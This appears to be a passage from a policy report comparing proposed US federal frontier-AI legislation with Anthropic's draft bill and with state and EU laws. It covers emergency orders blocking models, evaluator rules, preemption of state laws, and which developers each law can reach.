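| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Proof | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk"; a preliminary finding is enough for up to 45 days | Commerce must persuade the court of a foreseeable, imminent risk |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden on the same subjects; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

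Both bills use California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary issue a provisional order as soon as a preliminary review pointed to a risk of harm on that scale. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The orders could also cover development and internal use, so officials could act before a release.

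The developer could challenge the order in court only after it became final, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. The government kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in June, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long before a judge considered the evidence. But unlike Anthropic in June, the developer would see that evidence, and Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

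The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent a repeat of the June controls, because the Commerce Department justified them by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and officials could give the same reason again.

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

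The bills also differ on outside evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would only have to register, not meet any standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The September accord has the same problem.

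Anthropic lost two products because of an official's letter in June, so it had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill reads like a company protecting itself from a capricious government, but also considers its provisions on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

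Either bill would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July text has no time limit. In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would set stricter rules than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if it injured no one, and could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. State attorneys general could help enforce these rules and could still use general laws against deception and hacking, so a suit like Bonta's could go ahead.

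The loss would come later, if a state wanted to go further than Congress had. The FRONTIER Act lets officials update the rules for safety frameworks, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave almost every improvement to Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

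### Who is within reach

In the table, "domestic" means based in the place that made the law. For the EU's AI Act, Mistral is domestic and OpenAI is foreign.

| Rules | Domestic signatory | Domestic non-signatory | Foreign company selling in the market | Foreign publisher of open weights | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Promise without a penalty | Nothing | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | Only if it signs |
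| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, if large enough | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if large enough | On paper, if large enough | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it could lose the market | On paper; fines hard to collect | No |
| Deception and investor law | Yes, for what it promised | Only for other false claims | Yes, for claims made to local customers or investors | Rarely | No |
| Computer-access law | Yes | Yes | Yes | For its own break-ins, not its users' | Charges against individual hackers, seldom a trial |
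| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could forbid publication, but not recall copies | No |

Law makes the most difference to domestic companies that refuse to sign voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon have not joined the September accord, but California can fine them for ignoring their own safety frameworks, just as it can fine OpenAI. A regulator has similar leverage over foreign companies that want local customers, because it can threaten to close the market to them. Competition with China is a weak objection to these rules, because none of them makes a developer wait for approval before an ordinary release, and a Chinese company of the same size selling in California or Europe has the same duties there as its American rivals.

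Chinese developers that publish their weights are much harder to reach. The AI Act covers models that people in Europe can download, even for free, and its exemptions for open models do not extend to those with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore fine Z.ai up to 3% of its annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, so the €15 million limit would apply, and a fine that large would hurt the company. But a company with no staff or bank account in Europe could decline to pay. The Commission could also put pressure on the websites that host the weights and the cloud companies that run them, but this would inconvenience European businesses more than a criminal who had already saved a copy.

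Size thresholds also exempt some developers. Z.ai's revenue is well below California's $500 million threshold, so it would not have to publish a framework there, even though GLM-5.3 could build exploits almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss capable models. If better methods halve the computing needed every eight months, as in the earlier example about chips, then 16 months from now a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ today, and would fall outside both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise its threshold but not to lower it. The Commission, by contrast, can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

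None of these laws binds states, including the states that write them. The AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. American prosecutors have charged Chinese military hackers under computer-access law since 2014, but China does not hand over its officers for trial.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order blocking a model would also cover any later model trained largely on the blocked model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly working with them. A laboratory in Beijing that had already collected the outputs it needed could continue training.
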